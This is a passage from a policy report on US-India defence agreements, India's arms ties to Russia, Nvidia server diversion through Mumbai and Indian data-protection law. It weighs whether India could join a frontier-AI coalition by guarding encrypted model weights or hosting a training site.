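The Logistics Exchange Memorandum of Agreement (LEMOA) of August 2016 lets either military ask the other for fuel, food, repairs and similar support. If an Indian warship needs fuel during a joint exercise, an American tanker can provide it. India can later return an equal amount or pay the same price the American military pays. Each request needs its own approval, so the supplier can refuse, and the agreement creates no bases, as The Hindu reported.

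American law lets such agreements cover ammunition, the use of facilities and some construction at bases. The list of supplies in India's announcement, which Indian Defence Review reprinted, includes none of these. The announcement limits routine support to occasions such as port visits, exercises, training and disaster relief. India probably wanted to avoid supporting an American war by default. During the 1991 Gulf War, it let American transport aircraft refuel in Mumbai until political pressure forced the prime minister to stop.

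The two militaries have used LEMOA cautiously. ThePrint's *Quietly, India and US operationalise new military logistics sharing pact* reports that they began with small exchanges in the year after signing. An American P-8 patrol aircraft first refuelled in India's Andaman and Nicobar Islands in October 2020, more than four years after the signing.

India's right to refuse requests under LEMOA still matters. In June 2026 an American strike on a tanker off Oman, part of a blockade of Iran-linked shipping, killed three Indian sailors. India summoned an American diplomat to demand an end to such attacks (Mukherjee, Verma and Sharma, *India demands end to US attacks on ships after three sailors killed*, 2026). LEMOA does not oblige India to refuel the ships enforcing that blockade.

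India negotiated harder over the Communications Compatibility and Security Agreement (COMCASA) of September 2018. The agreement lets the United States supply encrypted radios and data links for the American aircraft India buys. Before then, India's P-8I patrol aircraft carried commercial-grade equipment and could not join secure American voice networks. The Diplomat (2018) adds that it could let Indian crews see a shared, live picture of an exercise or operation, with data from American and other friendly forces.

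ThePrint reported that many in the Indian military feared this equipment could leak data to an adversary such as Pakistan, which flies American F-16s. Rosen and Jackson reply that Washington can separate the data it sends to different countries, so India and Pakistan would not see each other's information. This prevents accidental leaks, but the United States could still choose to share India's data, so India also asked for legal protection.

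The Heritage Foundation's *COMCASA* lists several changes India won. The agreement lasts ten years and can end earlier with six months' notice. While it is in force, the United States cannot switch off the encrypted systems and needs India's consent to share data from Indian aircraft or ships with anyone else. The text is confidential, so outsiders have to rely on officials' descriptions.

The Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA) of October 2020 lets India and the United States share maps, sea and air charts, and data on the earth's gravity and magnetism. These data can make missiles more accurate, because a missile's guidance system has to correct for small differences in gravity along its path. ThePrint's *The 3 foundational agreements with US* reports that most of the data are unclassified, but that the two countries can also exchange secret satellite and sensor data, which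 they must keep from third parties.

Any changes India made to the Basic Exchange and Cooperation Agreement (BECA) are not public. Under the usual American version, neither side has to supply any particular map, and the recipient cannot sell the data. Signing was delayed by more than a decade, more because of opposition from the left-wing parties that also opposed the nuclear deal than because of these terms.

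### Has American intelligence helped India?

The best evidence that the United States shares useful intelligence with India comes from a 2017 standoff on India's border with China. Indian and Chinese troops faced each other for more than two months at Doklam, a plateau claimed by both China and Bhutan. American intelligence on Chinese deployments helped India judge how to respond and changed India's view of COMCASA, according to Little India's *US' Comcasa Assurance*, which summarises an Economic Times report.

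The United States may also have given India satellite images of Chinese positions before a border clash in December 2022. U.S. News & World Report reported this in March 2023, citing unnamed sources, but the White House would not confirm it.

The United States shared intelligence with India during the Doklam standoff, before the two countries had signed COMCASA or BECA, so it can evidently do so without them when it wants to. The agreements probably make sharing faster and more routine, but they don't guarantee it. An AI agreement built the same way would leave India dependent on an American decision each time.

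### What do the newer arrangements add?

India and the United States signed a Security of Supply Arrangement in August 2024 to deal with slow deliveries. Each can ask the other to give its defence orders priority, and Paul (2025) expects this to move Indian orders up the American queue. The arrangement isn't binding, and it probably wouldn't help a civilian Indian data centre get Nvidia chips sooner.

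In October 2025 the two defence ministers signed a new ten-year framework despite a tariff dispute between their governments. The U.S. Department of War's *Framework for the U.S.-India Major Defense Partnership* (2025) says the two countries plan to protect classified information better, work together on military AI, review export controls and share facilities for testing defence equipment. These are useful subjects for later agreements, but the plan to cooperate on AI does not itself grant access to any model.

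India already gets easier terms on American exports than most countries that are not American allies. The policy analyst Dhruva Jaishankar (2025) told a congressional committee that the first Trump administration had put India in the top category for exceptions to export licensing. This can help an Indian company buy sensitive equipment, but it doesn't clear its engineers to see classified information.

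The Quad, a group of India, the United States, Japan and Australia, doesn't fill that gap either. The four countries first worked together after the Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004, revived the group in 2017 and now hold the Malabar naval exercise together. Izuyama recounts that India frustrated the others by abstaining on resolutions condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine and by buying more Russian oil. India was due to host a summit of the four leaders in 2025, but it did not take place that year.

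The Quad has no treaty and no common rules for secrets, so its members rely on agreements between pairs of countries. India's agreement with Japan, published by Japan's foreign ministry as *Security Measures for the Protection of Classified Military Information*, covers only defence-related information. India could not use it to share American secrets with Japan without Washington's consent. A coalition of ten governments would have 45 such pairs, so it would need one set of rules for all members.

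### Could India guard part of a model's weights?

India could probably guard one part of an encrypted model without much risk to the other members. The standard way to enforce Forethought's two-thirds rule for unlocking the weights is secret sharing, which splits the key rather than the model. The project picks a random curve that has the key as one of its points and gives each founder a different point. If seven founders must agree, the project uses a type of curve that takes seven points to determine, and anyone with only six learns nothing about the key.

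With the nine founders Forethought names, a thief would need six parts of the key. If India joined as the tenth member, a thief would need seven. A thief who already had India's part would then need six of the other nine, as many as before India joined. Admitting India would therefore not make the key easier to steal, even if India's security failed completely.

Giving India one of the parts used to unlock the model would make unlocking slightly harder in an emergency if India refused to cooperate or lost its part. The project could later replace all the parts and leave India out. India's old part would not work with the new ones, so that part is easier to revoke than a copy of the weights, provided the other founders destroy their old parts.

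India would need only a secure room, tamper-resistant hardware, a small cleared staff and a rule about who can approve an unlocking. It already handles American encryption equipment under COMCASA. But COMCASA covers military communications, so the two governments would need a new agreement to use similar arrangements for a civilian model.

### Could India host a secure training site?

Hosting a training site would be much riskier, because the chips have to work with the whole model. Some newer chips can keep data encrypted in memory, which helps against a dishonest technician but offers less protection against a government that controls the building. The existing agreements cover only part of what such a site would need:

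| Need | Existing rules for military material | Missing for a civilian AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared staff | Each government protects the other's secrets to the owner's standard | A way to vet civilian engineers that both governments accept |
| Company secrets | The industrial annex covers classified defence information at private firms | Protection for weights and training methods that no government has classified |
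| Inspection | Security experts may visit for consultations | Surprise inspections, or inspectors who stay at the site |
| Onward transfer | Recipients need consent to pass on secrets or equipment | Rules on what staff remember, and on using the model's outputs to train another |

The US government could fill some of these gaps by classifying the weights as military information. GSOMIA would then probably apply, but the company could no longer give the weights directly to an Indian partner, because classified information has to pass between governments. Many foreign engineers already working on the model could also lose access. Classification would also make the project look more like a weapons programme, which would make the project harder for India to defend to other developing countries.

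A separate agreement on civilian AI secrets would avoid these problems. It would have to specify which company information India must protect, who may see it and what happens after a leak. India has traditionally protected trade secrets through contracts and court decisions rather than a dedicated law, so an American company would probably want the Indian government to promise protection. The agreement would also need strict limits on who could enter the site, partly because of India's military ties with Russia.

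Inspection would be the hardest part to negotiate. American law requires Washington to check how buyers use its weapons, and in 2009 India reluctantly accepted such checks. P.K. Ghosh, a retired Indian naval officer whom Rosen and Jackson cite, says India won assurances that American inspectors would stay away from its military bases. An AI training site would need far closer supervision. An inspector who visited once a year, with notice, could easily miss somebody copying the model's weights over a few days.

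It may be best to build the site on a civilian campus. India could place it on a list of sites open to inspectors, as it did with some of its reactors under the nuclear deal. Inspectors could then stay there permanently without entering a military base. India might also prefer inspectors from several member countries to an entirely American team, since that would look less like a foreign government policing its territory.

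The two governments would also have to agree on who can shut down the site. COMCASA bars the United States from switching off India's encrypted systems while the agreement is in force. After the loss of Anthropic's models in June 2026, India would have good reason to ask for the same promise on AI, but that promise would conflict with the kill switches in Forethought's plan. A compromise might let any founder stop a training run but require several to agree before India loses a model that its hospitals or banks already use.

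### Do the agreements erode India's autonomy?

Indian critics see the agreements as steps toward dependence on Washington. Open's *A Bad Deal* calls COMCASA an erosion of sovereignty and part of a series of concessions since the late 1990s. Ghosh supported the logistics agreement but opposed the ones on communications and maps. He argued that Indian forces were unlikely to fight alongside Americans, so they had no reason to tie themselves to American codes and procedures.

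Officials say the agreements permit cooperation without requiring it. Defence ministry officials said COMCASA did not commit India to buying American weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *COMCASA sets ground for transfer of US military tech*. Manohar Parrikar, the defence minister who signed LEMOA, said it had nothing to do with setting up a base. Tellis (2016) also wrote in *Not a Military Alliance Pact* that LEMOA created no alliance. Rosen and Jackson write that Indonesia, Malaysia and South Africa signed similar agreements while belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement.

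The officials are right about India's legal obligations. None of the four agreements requires India to fight, buy weapons or open a base, nor does any require the United States to defend India. ThePrint published a warning against expecting too much from such agreements. It recalled that Pakistan once wrongly thought its own defence pact would compel Washington to help it in a war with India.

But the critics are also right that a country can become dependent without signing away any legal rights. COMCASA expires in September 2028 unless the two governments extend it. India will be free to let it lapse, but its patrol aircraft would then probably lose secure contact with American forces, and India might have to replace some of the aircraft's equipment. Dependence on an American AI model could be harder to end, because a replacement would have to be nearly as capable and Indian companies might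 have built thousands of services on the original.

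## Do India's arms ties to Russia rule out sharing frontier AI?

India's arms ties to Russia are a good reason to keep a full copy of a frontier model away from any network that Russian equipment or technicians can reach, but a much weaker reason to stop India from using such a model. The most worrying evidence is that in 2024 an Indian drug company shipped thousands of Nvidia's AI chips to Russia through ordinary trade, without breaking Indian law.

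### How much does India still depend on Russian arms?

Russia is still India's largest arms supplier, but its share of India's arms imports fell from 70% in 2011–15 to 51% in 2016–20 and 40% in 2021–25, according to *Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025*, a fact sheet from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026). France now supplies 29% and Israel 15%. India's total arms imports fell by only 4% between the last two periods, so Russian deliveries to India fell by about a quarter.

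Russia's arms exports have meanwhile come to depend more on India. Sales to Algeria, China and Egypt fell sharply, and India's share of the total roughly doubled, to 48%.

The import figures understate India's dependence because they count deliveries of major arms, not the upkeep of arms India already has. A fighter delivered in 2005 doesn't appear in the recent figures, but it still needs spare parts and upgrades. India has about 260 Russian-designed Su-30 fighters, more than any other type in its air force. In March 2026, India approved new engine units for them, according to the Russian site www1.ru (2026). India can do much of the maintenance itself, and Izuyama notes that it has passed on its know-how to Indonesia, Vietnam and Malaysia. But India may still have to buy the parts from Russia.

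India would find it even harder to give up weapons it develops jointly with Russia. The two countries set up a company in 1998 to develop BrahMos, a cruise missile that flies at nearly three times the speed of sound. India owns 50.5% of the company and has gradually replaced Russian parts with its own, but the missile is based on a Russian design. India now exports it, starting with the Philippines, so a break with Moscow could also hurt India's customers. The United States sanctioned the Russian partner in 2014 but has not sanctioned the joint company.

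### Why has Washington not sanctioned India over the S-400?

The S-400 is a mobile Russian air-defence system whose missiles can hit aircraft up to 400 km away. India began seeking it in 2015, according to The Week (2026), and in October 2018 agreed to buy five squadrons for about $5.4 billion. The United States had already warned that the deal could trigger sanctions under CAATSA, its 2017 law against buyers of major Russian arms (Taheran, 2018, *India Closes on Russian Missile System Deal*).

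The law requires the president to impose at least five sanctions from a list on anyone who knowingly makes a "significant transaction" with Russia's defence or intelligence sectors. It applies to people and organisations, so Washington would have had to choose an Indian person or organisation to sanction. IDSA, an Indian defence institute, named two possible targets: a council headed by the defence minister and a board headed by the ministry's top civil servant. Sanctions on either could have blocked American arms sales to India as well as Russian ones.

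In 2018, Congress let the president waive sanctions on a buyer of Russian arms. According to the Carnegie Endowment, he had to certify that the waiver served fundamental American security interests, and that the buyer was cooperating with the United States and reducing its dependence on Russian arms. Carnegie considered these conditions very restrictive, but the Heritage Foundation (2021) thought India appeared to meet them. India's import figures support Heritage's view, although buying the S-400 added to its dependence on Russia.

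Successive administrations put off deciding whether to sanction India. In January 2020 an American official said India would get no blanket waiver (The Diplomat, *Senior US Official*, 2020). In October 2021 a Republican and a Democratic senator asked President Biden not to impose sanctions (Arms Control Association, *Lawmakers Pressure Biden to Waive India Sanctions*, 2021). The State Department still had not decided that November (Janes, *US says 'no decision' on Indian CAATSA waiver*), and the first squadron began operating in Punjab a month later.

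In July 2022 the House of Representatives voted 330 to 99 for an amendment supporting a waiver, according to Firstpost, but the final law did not include it. Defence Industry Europe repeats a claim that India received a special waiver, but the claim probably comes from mistaking the House vote for a law. The United States later imposed a tariff on India over Russian oil, but it has never sanctioned India over the missiles.

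India used the S-400 in its brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025. Free Press Journal's *India's Air Defence Gets Stronger As Fourth S-400 Squadron Arrives From Russia* reports that the system shot down a Pakistani surveillance aircraft 300 km away. Senjo M R's *Russia responds to India's S-400 tender for 5 more squadrons* (2026) adds that it destroyed many other aircraft and kept Pakistani pilots at least 200 km from the border. Pakistan denies such losses, but India was evidently satisfied with the system.

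In February 2026 India approved the purchase of 288 more S-400 missiles for about $1 billion, and in March it cleared plans for five more squadrons. Russia had submitted an offer by late August. Indian defence sources put the squadrons' cost at over Rs 50,000 crore, or about $5.4 billion, and expected deliveries to start about three years after signing. Russia has not yet completed the first order. The fourth squadron arrived in mid-2026, and the fifth may not come until early 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *India could get its fifth S-400 system from Russia early next year* (2026).

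A second contract would be a new transaction under CAATSA, so Washington would again have to either decide whether to sanction India or put off the decision. The contract would also make it harder for a president to certify that India is reducing its dependence on Russia.

### Why did Turkey lose the F-35?

Washington treated Turkey, a NATO member, much more harshly than India for buying the same Russian system, the S-400. Turkey was a partner in the F-35 programme and planned to buy about 100 of the jets, America's most advanced export fighter. When the first S-400 parts reached Turkey in July 2019, Washington expelled it from the programme within a week. In December 2020 it also sanctioned Turkey's arms-buying agency under CAATSA. *India's Purchase of the S-400* (Parpiani, Kapoor and Singh, 2021) notes that these sanctions came shortly before the first Indian team left to train on the system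 in Russia.

American officials feared that the radar of an S-400 in Turkey could record how F-35s looked from many angles as they took off, landed and trained nearby. Russia might obtain those recordings during maintenance or through a hidden connection, which could help its crews detect the F-35 in a war.

India had no F-35s, so its S-400s put no comparable secret at risk. Washington also wanted India's help against China. The two cases suggest that a formal alliance matters less than whether a Russian system operates near something the United States urgently wants to keep secret. Politics matters too. In February 2025, President Trump spoke of eventually offering F-35s to India even though it already had the S-400.

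Expelling a partner is also expensive. Turkish companies made more than 900 parts for the F-35, and the Pentagon expected to spend over $500 million to move the work elsewhere. Expelling India from an AGI coalition would be a worse problem, because the coalition could not take back what Indian researchers had learned. The coalition should therefore settle its terms on Russian arms before sharing anything sensitive with India.

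### Could Russia reach AI secrets through its arms?

Turkey lost its role in the F-35 programme because the Russian S-400 radars it bought could have collected a lot of data about the aircraft. That danger hardly applies to AI research, since an S-400 radar cannot access files in a data centre.

India's arms ties to Russia would matter more if India used an American model in its air defences. Outlook Business reports that the S-400 is part of a larger air-defence grid linked by the air force's command network. If an American model helped run that network, a Russian technician servicing the S-400 might be able to study the model's answers or tamper with them. A coalition could ban its models from any network connected to Russian equipment, but this would be a significant sacrifice for India because the ban would cover much of its air defence.

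Russian personnel are a more serious risk to model weights and research. Arms sales bring instructors, repair teams and joint-venture engineers into regular contact with Indian officials, and intelligence officers can use these contacts to recruit spies. The KGB archivist Vasili Mitrokhin smuggled notes to Britain that describe many Soviet sources in India during the Cold War. That evidence is too old to show much about how well India protects secrets today.

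The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Takes Aim at Third-Country Sanctions Evaders and Russian Producers* (2024) reports a more recent case, in which Russia used Denvas, an Indian company run by several Russian nationals, to obtain American microelectronics for advanced weapons as late as 2023. This shows that Russian buyers can operate inside India, but not that they can get into a guarded laboratory. Russia can also spy without an arms contract, including by targeting laboratories in America or Britain directly.

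Russia could also put pressure on the Indian government. If India ran short of missiles during a war, Russia might ask for technical secrets in return for quick deliveries. But India could probably refuse, because it buys almost half of Russia's arms exports and Russia could hardly risk losing it as a customer.

The US government seems to think the risk is manageable for some advanced weapons. In October 2024, it agreed to sell India 31 MQ-9B drones, even though India already had three squadrons of Russian S-400s. Model weights need stricter protection than a drone, because a thief could copy and run them without the reverse engineering needed to reproduce a captured drone.

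### How did Nvidia chips reach Russia through Mumbai?

India's trade in AI servers with Russia is stronger evidence against sharing frontier AI with India than anything known about its Russian missiles. Bloomberg's *An Indian Pharma Firm Is Sending Nvidia Chips to Russia at War* (2024, reprinted in The Edge Malaysia) uses trade records to trace shipments by Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai. From April to August 2024, the company sent Russia 1,111 of Dell's most advanced servers, worth about $300 million. At least 998 of them contained Nvidia H100s. Each of these servers holds eight H100s, so Russia received about 8,000 of the chips, more than ten times the number that counts as "significant" compute under the American rule of November 2026.

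Most of the servers came from Malaysia. Shreya sold them to two Russian trading companies, one of which had a director who used to run a tourism agency. Shreya began in Moscow in 1995 and owed most of its debt to a Russian state bank that finances the arms industry. It had stopped selling to two earlier customers two months before the United States sanctioned them.

None of this was illegal in India, which had not joined the American and European sanctions. By then India had become the second-largest supplier of restricted technology to Russia, after China. An American official complained that Delhi had shown little interest in the problem. An Indian official replied that the country's exports complied fully with its own laws and its international non-proliferation obligations. The EU's sanctions envoy attributed the growth in exports to the rupees Russia had earned from selling oil, rather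 than to Indian policy. That may well be right, but a coalition would need a government that stopped such sales, whatever their cause.

On 30 October 2024 the United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies and two Indian citizens, according to MyInd's *US adds 19 Indian firms to sanction list*. One of the companies was Shreya, whose shipments the Treasury put at "tens of millions of dollars". This was far below Bloomberg's estimate, and the Treasury did not explain the difference. Other firms had sent machine tools, radar equipment and electronics. The State Department accused one, Futrevo, of supplying the maker of Russia's Orlan drones. Another, Ascend Aviation, had made more than 700 shipments, including American aircraft parts (Business Today, 2024).

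The sanctions appear to have changed the behaviour of at least one company. Telangana Today's *US removes four Indian firms from sanctions list* (2026) reports that Washington removed four of the Indian firms, but not Shreya, from its list on 30 June 2026. One of the four, Galaxy Bearings, had strengthened its export checks, according to its lawyers, King & Spalding. Free Press Journal also mentions programmes to teach Indian companies about export controls. These steps are useful, but they don't make it illegal under Indian law to repeat what Shreya did.

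### What safeguards would work for AI?

Model weights are much easier to send abroad than servers. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Someone could send it to Russia over an ordinary 1-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours, without going through customs. Four of the Dell servers that Shreya exported have enough memory to hold such a model, so Russia could run about 250 copies on the 998 servers known to have H100s. Chip controls would therefore still limit the damage from stolen weights, because they limit how many copies Russia could run.

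The right safeguard depends on what India receives:

| What India receives | How it could reach Russia | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over an API | A reseller gives Russian customers access | Identity checks and limits on bulk use |
| AI chips | A dealer exports them again | Regular counts and a ban on resale without permission |
| Research posts | Russian intelligence recruits a scientist | Vetting, and separate staff for AI and Russian arms |
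| Part of the key to encrypted weights | A spy steals it, or Moscow presses India for it | A rule that several other founders must also agree |
| A full copy of the weights | An insider or hacker copies the file | A civilian site with inspectors and very slow outgoing connections |

Limiting the speed of a site's outgoing connection can give guards time to notice a theft. At 1 megabit a second, copying a 2-terabyte file would take about six months. A training site can work with such a limit because it has little reason to send out large files. The limit would be harder to keep at a site that answers questions from millions of users, and it would not stop an employee from carrying out a storage drive.

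India's defence agreements cover only military material, so it would also need a law forbidding anyone to pass the coalition's technology to another country without permission. India would probably accept such a law more readily than a ban that named Russia. But it would have to enforce the law against its own companies, and the Shreya case gives Washington reason to ask for proof of enforcement before sending anything valuable.

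### Is India's reliance on Russia a legacy or a choice?

India's defenders say that it inherited most of its dependence on Russian arms. Moscow sold it advanced weapons during the Cold War, when Western governments often would not, and nobody can replace a large air force in a few years. Russia also supported India after the Indian nuclear tests of 1998. Izuyama recounts that Russia agreed to revive the dormant Kudankulam reactor project while the United States imposed sanctions.

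They also see Russia as a hedge against an American cut-off, and as a friend that India should not leave entirely to China. Moscow has leased India nuclear-powered attack submarines, which no other country has done. India's recent and planned orders from other countries include up to 140 combat aircraft from France and six submarines from Germany, according to George and colleagues.

Critics can answer that India's existing Russian arsenal explains why it needs spare parts for old fighters, but not why it cleared the purchase of five new S-400 squadrons four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. India is also considering the Pantsir, a Russian short-range air-defence system. Russia isn't a very dependable hedge either. IntelliNews' *India clears five more S-400 systems from Russia* attributes a delay of nearly three years in the first order to the war, during which Moscow probably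 prioritised replacing its own losses.

The critics are right that India is choosing Russia again for air defence, but across its whole arsenal India is slowly moving away from Russia. If India signs the new air defence contract soon, the first squadrons will arrive around 2030 and could need Russian support for decades. An AGI coalition can't wait that long for the dependence to end. If it wants India as a member, it will have to let India keep its Russian arms and insist on separate sites, networks and staff for AI.

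## Would India's data rules obstruct a joint project?

India's data rules would do little to slow a joint AI project today. Most personal data can legally leave the country, and the strictest rule covers only payment data. The greater risk is that the government can tighten the rules without a new law, and stricter rules could force a coalition to run its models inside India.

### What does Indian law require now?

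Data localisation means requiring companies to store or process certain data inside the country. India's reputation for it comes partly from proposals it later dropped. In 2018 a committee led by retired Supreme Court judge B.N. Srikrishna proposed a draft bill that would have made companies keep a copy of all personal data in India and process the most critical data only there. The government withdrew a softer version of the bill in 2022, and Parliament passed a much more permissive law in 2023.

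India's new law, *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (India Code, 2023), lets companies send personal data to any country that the government has not restricted. *Digital gaps to fill in trade pacts* (George and Kishore, 2026) reports that the government had restricted no countries by August 2026. This is little evidence of its intentions, because its power to restrict transfers does not take effect until May 2027.

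The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) add a stronger power, which lets the government require "significant data fiduciaries" to keep certain types of personal data in India. The government chooses those types on the advice of a committee that includes its own officials. It can designate a company as a significant data fiduciary if the company handles a lot of sensitive data or poses a risk to security, public order or elections. A company that disobeys risks a fine of up to Rs 150 crore (about $16 million). That is small for OpenAI or Google, but the government can block a company's service after repeated fines.

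The duties take effect in three stages. The provisions creating a Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose the fines, came into force on 13 November 2025. Since 13 November 2026, companies have been able to apply to the board to become consent managers, which handle people's permissions to share data much as the India Stack's account aggregators do (Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*). Almost everything else, including the rules on consent, security and transfers, starts on 13 May 2027. Sharma (2026), in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*, still gave that date in September. The board may not be ready, because the government had not finalised any appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026).

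The payments rule is older and stricter, and the International Trade Administration's *India Country Commercial Guide* notes that the 2023 Act leaves such rules in place. The Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, issued the payments rule in April 2018 and gave payment companies six months to store all their payment data, including names, account details, PINs and amounts, only in India. The bank's guidance in *Storage of Payment System Data* lets a company process a payment abroad if it deletes the foreign copy within one business day or 24 hours, whichever comes first. For international payments, the company may keep a copy of the Indian part abroad. The bank has enforced the rule against large American companies, including Mastercard, which it barred from taking on new Indian customers for almost a year starting in 2021.

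### Why does India want data kept at home?

One reason for localisation is to give Indian authorities access to data. The Reserve Bank of India's order *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) says the bank needs "unfettered supervisory access" to payment records. Indian police also complain about access, because American law generally forbids American companies to give the contents of messages directly to a foreign government. The police must usually go through a treaty process that can take many months. Localisation helps the Reserve Bank more than it helps the police, because an American company with a server in Mumbai still has to obey American law.

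The Srikrishna committee also wanted to protect Indians from foreign surveillance and the country from damage to undersea cables. It hoped that storing data in India would help the country build its own AI industry, though this argument is weak. If Google stores Indians' emails in Visakhapatnam, India gains a data centre, but Indian startups get no right to train on the emails.

IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, told the US government that India's digital rules serve fair competition and citizens' rights. George and Kishore think India also wants to remain free to use industrial policy as companies deliver more goods and services digitally.

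### What does Washington object to?

The Office of the US Trade Representative sent its annual report on foreign trade barriers to Congress on 31 March (USTR, 2026). Rediff's *US raises concerns over India's data protection, internet shutdown policies* (2026) quotes USTR's complaint that India's payments rule makes it harder to detect fraud and protect global networks. The objection is fair, because a card company looks for fraud by comparing each payment with years of others around the world, and it cannot build a history of domestic Indian payments abroad if it has to delete the copies held there every day. It could train a fraud detector in India and combine it with its global system, but that costs more and may miss some patterns.

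The Trade Representative also objects to the Indian government's power to restrict data transfers and to demand personal data from companies. *India's Digital Regulation in Focus* (2026), by the American law firm Sidley, advises companies to check whether they may have to move AI training or everyday use of their models to India.

India has made only a vague promise in response. In the White House's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) of February, both countries promise to deal with "discriminatory or burdensome practices" that hinder digital trade, and to work toward rules on such trade in a later, fuller agreement. The statement doesn't mention data localisation or give a deadline. The two sides were still discussing localisation in June, according to The Week's *The last mile home* (2026). In November, American trade officials visited New Delhi to discuss AI, financial services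 and other subjects, but an Indian official said the meetings were not part of the formal negotiations. Business Standard's *AI, data safety, intellectual property issues on US trade team agenda* (2026) adds that the first phase of the trade deal mainly covers goods, customs and other barriers. Binding rules on data are therefore likely to come late, if at all.

India's trade agreement with Britain, in force since July 2026, suggests how reluctant India is to make binding commitments on data. George and Kishore point out that the agreement neither guarantees the free flow of data nor forbids localisation. It does give Britain a way to seek any better terms that India later grants to another country. A concession to the United States could therefore lead to the same concession to Britain, which gives India more reason to withhold it.

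### Which parts of an AI project would the rules affect?

The effect depends on the task. Where the rules get in the way, the project may be able to leave the data in India and bring the model to them:

| Task | Do the rules get in the way? | Would bringing the model to India help? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on public text | Slightly | No, because copies of the text are already abroad |
| Fine-tuning on health or financial records | Yes, especially for payments | Yes, but the project would still need consent |
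| Serving Indian users | Not much now, but possibly a lot after May 2027 | Yes, but it would put model weights in India |
| Sharing safety-test results | Rarely | Rarely |

In pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, the model learns from trillions of words of text. The 2023 Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else was legally required to publish. A developer can use what a woman writes about herself on her blog, but the Act may cover what her neighbour posts about her. No developer can sort that much text by who made each piece of personal data public and why. Training the model in Texas would not necessarily avoid the problem, because the Act also covers processing done abroad if it is connected with services offered in India.

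The Act exempts research that does not lead to decisions about particular people, but it is unclear whether training a commercial model counts as research. The government could clarify this and has good reason to, since Indian developers have the same problem.

The project might want to fine-tune its model (train it further on a smaller, specialised set of data) using ten years of Indian hospital and payment records. The central bank's order would keep domestic payment records in India, and its 24-hour allowance covers only payment processing. The 2023 Act would let hospital records leave, but it requires consent for a specific purpose, and a patient who agreed to treatment has not agreed to AI training. Because the Act covers only identifiable people, a hospital could remove names and other identifying details, but someone can often recognise a patient from a rare illness and a few dates.

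The project could instead fine-tune the model in an American-run data centre in India. The records would stay in the country, and the company would keep control of the weights even though the weights would be there too. But the model might memorise some of the records, which would then leave India when the company took the new weights home.

Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much any one person's records can affect the training and by adding random noise. Adding or removing one person's records can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, where ε is a number that measures the protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's records can make a result at most about 11% more likely. However, more noise also makes the model learn less.

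The rules could matter most for serving Indian users. From May 2027, an AI company will have to explain what data it collects, offer that notice in English or any of 22 Indian languages, and send the Data Protection Board a detailed report of any leak within 72 hours. It will also usually need a parent's consent to handle the data of anyone under 18. This is awkward for OpenAI, which has many student users in India. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes a recent order on consent for children and people with disabilities. These duties cost money, but a company can meet them while keeping its models in America.

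If the Indian government added conversations with AI to the list of data that must stay in India, an AI company could not serve Indian users from abroad. A model has to process a question to answer it, so the company would have to run the model, and therefore keep a copy of its weights, in India. This would undermine a coalition that wanted to give India API access while keeping the weights elsewhere. India could also use the threat of such a rule to bargain for data centres or even a share in guarding the weights. Before its companies come to depend on the Indian market, the coalition should therefore ask India to promise not to impose such a rule.

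A project owned by governments would have another problem that private companies mostly avoid, because the 2025 rules let India set conditions on making personal data available to a foreign state or any body such a state controls. Forethought's coalition would probably count as such a body, so India could restrict the uses of Indian users' data even if it were a member. A treaty could settle those conditions in advance.

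Safety-test results should be easy to share, because scores, test questions and the model's answers seldom contain personal data. The main exception is a record of a real user trying to misuse the model, for example to make a weapon, but the Act largely exempts processing that helps prevent or investigate a crime under Indian law. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because a detailed account of how someone got past a model's safeguards could help others do the same. Bringing the model to India would help only if Indian testers wanted to hide their questions from the developer, who might otherwise train the model to pass.

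The Act is also lenient if India hosts the project, because it exempts most processing of foreigners' data that a company in India does under contract for someone abroad. The US Congress did not include a similar exemption for Indians' data when it gave American investigators access to foreign servers.

### Can the United States demand data stored in India?

American courts can order the disclosure of data stored in India if an American company controls it. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland. The act requires American providers to comply with valid legal demands for data in their possession or control, wherever the server is. Investigators generally need a judge's warrant for the contents of messages. If an Indian hospital stores its conversations with an AI model on Microsoft's servers in Hyderabad, localisation does not stop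 an American court from ordering Microsoft to hand them over.

Geist (2026) argues in *The Global Battle for Data Control* that Washington uses the CLOUD Act to claim access to data everywhere and trade policy to stop other countries from moving data out of its reach. He notes that the 2026 US trade report criticises more than 30 countries' restrictions on data without mentioning the CLOUD Act as a cause. This makes the American objections look one-sided, although India wants access to data too. Its 2025 rules let the government demand information from companies and, on national security grounds, forbid them to tell the person concerned. The rules also require companies to keep personal data and logs for at least a year, so both governments would have data to request.

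India could require Indian operators for its most sensitive data. Canada has proposed a similar rule, under which only providers beyond the reach of such foreign laws could hold government data. But this kind of rule would exclude American AI companies altogether, so it would obstruct a joint project far more than localisation does. Encryption offers only partial protection. It can protect stored files if the customer keeps the key, but an ordinary AI service has to decrypt a request to answer it.

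An agreement under the CLOUD Act would be more useful. Britain and Australia have signed such agreements, which let their investigators request data on serious crimes directly from American companies. If India had one, its police would have less need for data localisation, and an American company could ask a court to cancel some American demands for data that conflict with Indian law. Before approving an agreement, Washington must consider the other country's privacy protections and its commitment to the free flow of information. India's exemptions for its own agencies and its frequent internet shutdowns would count against it, as would any new localisation rule.

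## What did the technology initiatives of 2023 to 2025 deliver?

The US-India technology initiatives of 2023 to 2025 produced a chip-packaging plant, an astronaut flight and a large order for drones. They have not yet led an American company to teach India how to make the company's most advanced technology. The main attempt, a deal to build General Electric (GE) fighter engines in India, had no signed contract at the start of December 2026.

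### How did iCET work?

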